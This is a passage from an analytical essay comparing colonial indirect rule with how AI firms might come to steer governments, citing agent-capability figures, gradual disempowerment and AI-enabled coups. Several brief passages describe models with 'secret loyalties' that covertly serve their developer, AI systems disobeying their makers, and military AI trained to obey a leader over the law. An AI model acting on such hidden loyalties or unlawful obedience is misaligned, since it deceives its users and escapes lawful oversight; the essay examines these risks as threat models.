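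AI could give a firm similar power if a government ran its tax offices, hospitals or air defence on a service that the firm operated from abroad. That power would depend greatly on how the government obtained the AI. The ordinary version of Claude has safeguards that monitor use in real time and can sometimes intervene. The version for American national security agencies does not let Anthropic see what users ask, and its safeguards cannot interrupt them. A government that can demand the national security version is much harder to control than one that can get only the ordinary version.

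### A government that buys from abroad

The United States is an unusual customer because it has legal authority over the leading American developers. It can investigate them, order them to appear in court, restrict their business and threaten to compel them to supply a product. It can also pay enough for them to build special versions to its requirements. Any evidence the Anthropic dispute provides about the power of AI firms therefore mainly concerns their power over the government best placed to resist them.

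A smaller state that buys from abroad has fewer of these advantages. Suppose its revenue office uses a foreign model to decide which taxpayers to audit. The government could write a contract, but its courts might have no authority over the engineers who train the model or the computers that run it. It could fine the firm's local branch or block the service, but it would then need another way to choose whom to audit. If its business were worth little to the firm, threatening to leave would not achieve much.

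*The Invisible Charter* asks whether such a country could audit the system, replicate it or refuse it. These are good tests because a country could pass one and fail another. Its experts might be able to inspect a model they could never afford to build. It might also have a legal right to refuse the system but be unable to use that right once it had dismissed the staff who knew how to do the work without AI. The paper's guarantee that customers can leave would help secure the right, but a government would have to keep some of its own staff to be able to use it.

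India's large market alone may not protect its sovereignty. StratNews Global's *India’s Second Colonization* applies Stanger's argument to the country and warns that foreign firms could erode its sovereignty from within if they came to dominate its information, digital infrastructure and payment systems. That could happen if India allowed it, but its government has powers that the nawab of Bengal lost in 1765, including control of its own army and taxes.

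Governments outside the great powers have resisted technology firms before. Slobodian gives the example of Brazil, which took legal action when Musk's social network X did not comply with its rules. Brazil has since encouraged companies to store data and build data centres there. Slobodian thinks poorer countries could also act together, as many tried to do in the 1970s when rich countries controlled most of the world's cables and news agencies. But Brazil could do without X more easily than a government could do without the system that ran its tax office.

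Even a dependent buyer would differ from the nawab on most of the five powers. The foreign firm would have no troops in the country, no right to choose its rulers and no claim on its taxes beyond the price of the service. The buyer could also play American and Chinese suppliers against each other. The two cases would be most alike on the last power, because the buyer's law would have little hold over the people who controlled the system. If the buyer also lost the ability to change supplier, the relationship would be a form of informal influence, and the firm's advice would be hard to ignore.

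The buyer would also have to consider the government behind the firm. The US government threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the US military, and it might put similar pressure on a firm to withhold a service from a foreign customer. A small state could then have to deal with two outside powers, as Indian princes did after Parliament began to regulate the Company, and the firm might not be free to keep its promises to that state even if it wanted to.

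## Would AI remove the reasons for ruling through others?

Empires governed through local rulers because they were short of staff, knew little about the people they had conquered, and could not get those people to accept their right to rule. Capable AI could make up for much of the missing staff and knowledge. It is harder to see how AI would persuade people that a foreign company has a right to govern them.

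### What AI agents could do in late 2026

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, often by writing and running its own code. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates each task by how long human testers take to finish it, then checks which tasks the models can complete. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that the length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original results. The new tests include tasks that would take people far longer.

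Agents did less well in everyday work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives figures from the company's research teams. In October, agents completed without human help 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Some of this rise may have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring the training of new models to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished ones. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), benchmark trends at an 80 per cent success rate implied tasks 33 times as long as those that agents managed inside OpenAI.

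Agents were weakest where nobody could check the answer quickly. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Newer models improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above". OpenAI wrote in a September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), that people at the company still set the research priorities and decided whether to release a system.

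Governing includes both kinds of work. In Kano, clerks calculated the average tax per man in each village, and an agent could do that today. The village elders had the harder job of deciding how much each household could afford, using local facts that nobody had written down, and their neighbours had to live with the result. An administration also runs for years, deals with people who have reasons to lie to it and needs somebody to answer for its mistakes. The agents in these reports worked on computers and could not repair a road or arrest anyone. But OpenAI's success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, so agents may not remain this limited.

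### Staff who can refuse

Large organisations need many willing workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. 80,000 Hours points out that the leaders of such undertakings have to convince their workers that the work is good, or at least acceptable. A small group with an AI workforce could skip that step. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a few people could seize a state, applies the same reasoning to governments. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, which spreads power through society.

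Colonial governments also depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. The East India Company's army consisted largely of Indian soldiers, and the Company nearly lost northern India when many of them mutinied in 1857. In 1953 the British exiled Buganda's king, and Buganda's parliament refused to choose another. Automated weapons and offices would have made a colonial government much less vulnerable to the mutiny, but they would not have given the British a king whom the people of Buganda would accept.

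Officials can also soften a policy without openly refusing to apply it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that the people who apply a law use their own judgement, and that soldiers and police can question an order. This discretion can also harm the public, as it did in south-eastern Nigeria when native court clerks sold false translations. A government might therefore welcome AI officials. If it could control them, they would take no bribes, gather no followers and have no objections of conscience. But AI systems can disobey their makers, so the agency problem may move from human officials to machines.

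A system might also be too loyal to its maker. 80,000 Hours describes "secret loyalties", in which a developer trains a model to serve the developer's interests while it appears to work normally for the customer. A ministry that used such a model would resemble an Indian court where every clerk reported to the British Resident. Residents had to win over ministers and courtiers one at a time, and some courtiers later changed sides, whereas copies of a single model could work in every department at once.

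### What the ruler's headmen knew

An emir knew what each village had paid, and the Resident mostly had to take his word for it. AI could weaken this advantage. In *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024), Srivastava and Bullock argue that AI surveillance makes a population more "legible", the political scientist James Scott's term for people whom a state can easily identify, count and therefore govern. American agencies already use AI to look for fraud in claims on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people.

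The chief in the earlier example reports that his village can pay 60 in tax when it could pay 100. If an AI system could use bank records and satellite images of the crops to estimate the true figure at 95, he would have very little left to hide, and the dominant power could pay him much less for an honest report.

AI could also help a dominant power retain what it had learned. British officers in Kano changed so often that each new one had to learn about the emirate from scratch. A system that kept all the files and could answer questions about them would reduce this loss of knowledge.

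Better records would not settle every question. An AI system could have compared thousands of Gold Coast chiefs' conflicting claims to cocoa land in an afternoon, but the claims would still have come from people with something to gain. Many of the disputes were also about who ought to have the land, which no record could decide. People would also adapt to whatever the system measured, as litigants in Tunisia did when they claimed to be Tunisian or French depending on which court they preferred.

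A government that relied on a foreign AI firm could end up in a weaker position than the emir. The emir knew more about his villages than the British did, which gave him much of his bargaining power. If the firm's system read the tax returns, wrote the forecasts and kept the records, the firm might come to know more about the country than its ministers did. The ministers would then depend on the firm for information, as the Resident had depended on the emir.

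### What would make people accept it?

An emir's claim to rule came from his family and from custom, and a president's comes from winning an election. An AI system can't supply either, but it could help a government do its job well and so win approval. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a state run largely by AI might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. But someone may be pleased with a tax office run by a foreign firm and still deny that the firm has any right to set the tax.

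Rulers could also use AI to persuade people. Srivastava and Bullock expect governments to use it for propaganda tailored to each person, and firms to use it to make their own role seem normal. It is uncertain how well this would work on people who already distrust the sender. In the Women's War of 1929, repeated British assurances about the tax did not calm the protesters.

A firm would find it simpler to borrow the authority of a government that people already accept. If an AI system drafts a law and an elected parliament passes it, most citizens will regard it as parliament's law. In colonial terms, AI could replace most of the emir's clerks and tax collectors, but the dominant power would still want the emir because people accept his authority.

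### The invented example with cheaper staff

In the invented example of a conquered province, direct and indirect rule each raise 90 once the empire knows the province. Under direct rule, officials cost 30 and resistance to removing the ruler again costs L. Under indirect rule, the ruler keeps 36 and supervising him costs 10.

Suppose that AI cuts the cost of the empire's own staff from 30 to 5. If nothing else changes, direct rule becomes far more attractive. But AI could also help the empire control the ruler. If it reduces his share from 36 to 9, and the cost of supervising him from 10 to 2, indirect rule improves even more than direct rule does.

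| Situation | Direct rule | Indirect rule | Direct rule pays better if L is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 90 − 30 − L = 60 − L | 90 − 36 − 10 = 44 | 16 |
| AI replaces the empire's officials | 90 − 5 − L = 85 − L | 90 − 36 − 10 = 44 | 41 |
| AI also makes the ruler cheaper | 90 − 5 − L = 85 − L | 90 − 9 − 2 = 79 | 6 |

AI adds 25 to the value of direct rule and 35 to the value of indirect rule, so the empire has less reason to remove the ruler than before. Other numbers could reverse this result. In general, cheap AI favours whichever method it improves more, which may not always be direct rule.

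When the two methods cost nearly the same to run, the better choice depends on resistance. At an L of 20, direct rule would bring in 65, compared with 79 through the ruler. At an L of 3, direct rule would bring in 82, and the empire would do better to remove him. Legitimacy strongly affects L, since people who believe in their parliament or king will give up more to defend it. AI could therefore make an open takeover easier and also make a controlled government cheaper to keep. A firm would have the most reason to keep the government where people valued it most.

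Surveillance could change that. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with advanced AI might predict and stop unrest before it had any effect. L would then be small even if nearly everyone hated the new rulers, and those rulers would have little need for a respected intermediary.

Some of the ruler's 36 paid for judges, roads and schools. If AI did that work cheaply, or if he had been hiding money, cutting his share to 9 might not hurt his subjects. Otherwise, it would reduce their services. A ruler who keeps only 9 also has less reason to defend the arrangement. Most of the northern emirs supported the British during the revolt of 1906, when they had thrones, incomes and privileges to protect. If a dominant power took too much from its intermediary, he might wait to see who won a revolt before taking sides, as the emir of Gando did.

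For an AI firm, most of the 90 would come as contracts and favourable laws instead of taxes, and L would include lawsuits, lost customers and the reaction of other governments. An open takeover would also make the firm responsible for everything that went wrong. Srivastava and Bullock expect technology companies to become entangled with states, sometimes cooperating and sometimes competing, rather than replace them. The third row of the table gives one reason a firm might prefer this arrangement.

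### When a state no longer needs its citizens

The example assumes that revenue comes from the people of the province. *Gradual Disempowerment* considers what would happen if it no longer did. The paper argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to work in the economy and the administration, pay taxes and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make European states more responsive. A state that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to provide schools and extend political rights.

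Elections are the visible way people influence a government, but on this view the government's dependence on their cooperation may matter more. Most people pay taxes and obey laws without being forced to, and no state could use force on everyone who stopped.

AI could weaken each kind of dependence. If machines do most of the work, most tax revenue will come from AI profits rather than wages. If machines also do the work of police and soldiers, the government will no longer have to worry about whether its forces will obey. AI may also draft and interpret laws, which could become too complicated for citizens, or even politicians, to follow without more AI. Parliaments and elections could survive all this. Politicians would still vote, but they would turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean.

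Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue instead of by taxing its people. Citizens who pay no tax tend to participate less in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal.

Paying everyone an income from AI profits would help with poverty but not with this problem, which it might make worse. People whose taxes once funded the state would depend on it for their living, which would give the government power over them.

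In this account, people gradually lose influence without anyone having to plan it, as each ministry or company uses AI because it is cheaper or because its rivals do. Indirect rule differs because somebody holds the final say. The two could still occur together, since a firm would find it easier to steer a government that no longer needed to listen to its citizens.

### What colonial rulers needed from their subjects

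Colonial governments also depended on the people they ruled. Northern Nigeria's treasuries relied on farmers' taxes, and the East India Company needed Indian soldiers, clerks and weavers. Yet few colonial subjects had any say in how they were governed, so being needed was not enough to give people political power. It helped them mainly when they could withhold what the ruler wanted. The people of Buganda could organise a trade boycott, for example, and villagers could sometimes move away from a bad chief.

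A ruler's need for labour could make people's lives far worse where they could not refuse to work. The companies in the Congo Free State needed men to collect rubber, so their sentries took hostages and killed people to force the men to work. A company with machines for the job would have had no reason to take hostages, but it would also have had no reason to care whether the villagers lived or died, and might have driven them off the land.

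Colonial rulers could ignore their subjects more easily than European governments could ignore their citizens, partly because they could bring in troops from elsewhere. An automated army would give a government the same advantage over its own people. But colonial rulers still eventually lost money when taxpayers died. The Company's revenue from Bengal held up during the famine of 1770, but within two years its directors were worried enough about the returns to replace the whole collection system. If a government got its revenue from data centres, a famine might not reduce that revenue at all.

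Income from a few large sites also changes who is useful as an intermediary. In eastern Congo, an armed group taxed its mines directly but usually left household taxes to the chiefs, who knew what families could afford. A government funded by taxes from a few AI firms would not need anyone with that kind of knowledge, but it would need the firms, which could threaten to move or stop investing. A government that got most of its revenue from one firm would be little more independent than the nawab of Bengal, who lived on an allowance from the Company.

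### Law, rival firms and votes

These arguments assume that AI becomes much more capable and that nobody prevents the consequences. American law still firmly constrains American AI companies, and other countries could pass laws to keep people involved in government. A parliament could require a named official to approve every tax penalty, or make ministries keep enough staff to work without AI. Requiring approval would help only if the official understood what he was approving. Kulveit and colleagues fear that human review of AI decisions would come to depend on AI.

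Lawmakers might also be too slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which a century of technological change happens in ten years, while people and institutions work at their usual pace. At that rate, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and a parliament elected for four years would face forty years' worth of change before the next election. This is a forecast, and the acceleration measured so far is much smaller. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate.

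Rival firms are a better protection against rule by a single company. A finance ministry could ask models from three developers the same question and investigate when their answers differed. Opposition parties and journalists could use AI to examine the government's plans. 80,000 Hours thinks power might stay widely spread if many companies could build leading models, or if companies that fell behind could catch up. But competition would do little about the problem that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, and could speed it up. Five rival firms might each offer to replace a government's tax officials, and a country that refused them all might fall behind its neighbours.

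People also still control force and votes. Human soldiers and police can refuse orders, and coups almost never happen in mature democracies. A vote keeps its value when the voter stops being economically useful. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians take great care not to offend them. Norway was already a democracy when it began earning large sums from oil, and it still is. These examples suggest that established institutions can outlast the economic conditions that helped create them.

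Norway and the countries where pensioners vote are less reassuring examples for a state with automated forces, because they still have human soldiers and police. A government there that ignored an election would need thousands of people to go along with it. Once machines replaced those soldiers and police, an election result would stand only if whoever commanded the machines chose to respect it. 80,000 Hours warns that developers might train military AI to obey a head of state instead of the law, and that such a system would carry out unlawful orders some human soldiers would have refused.
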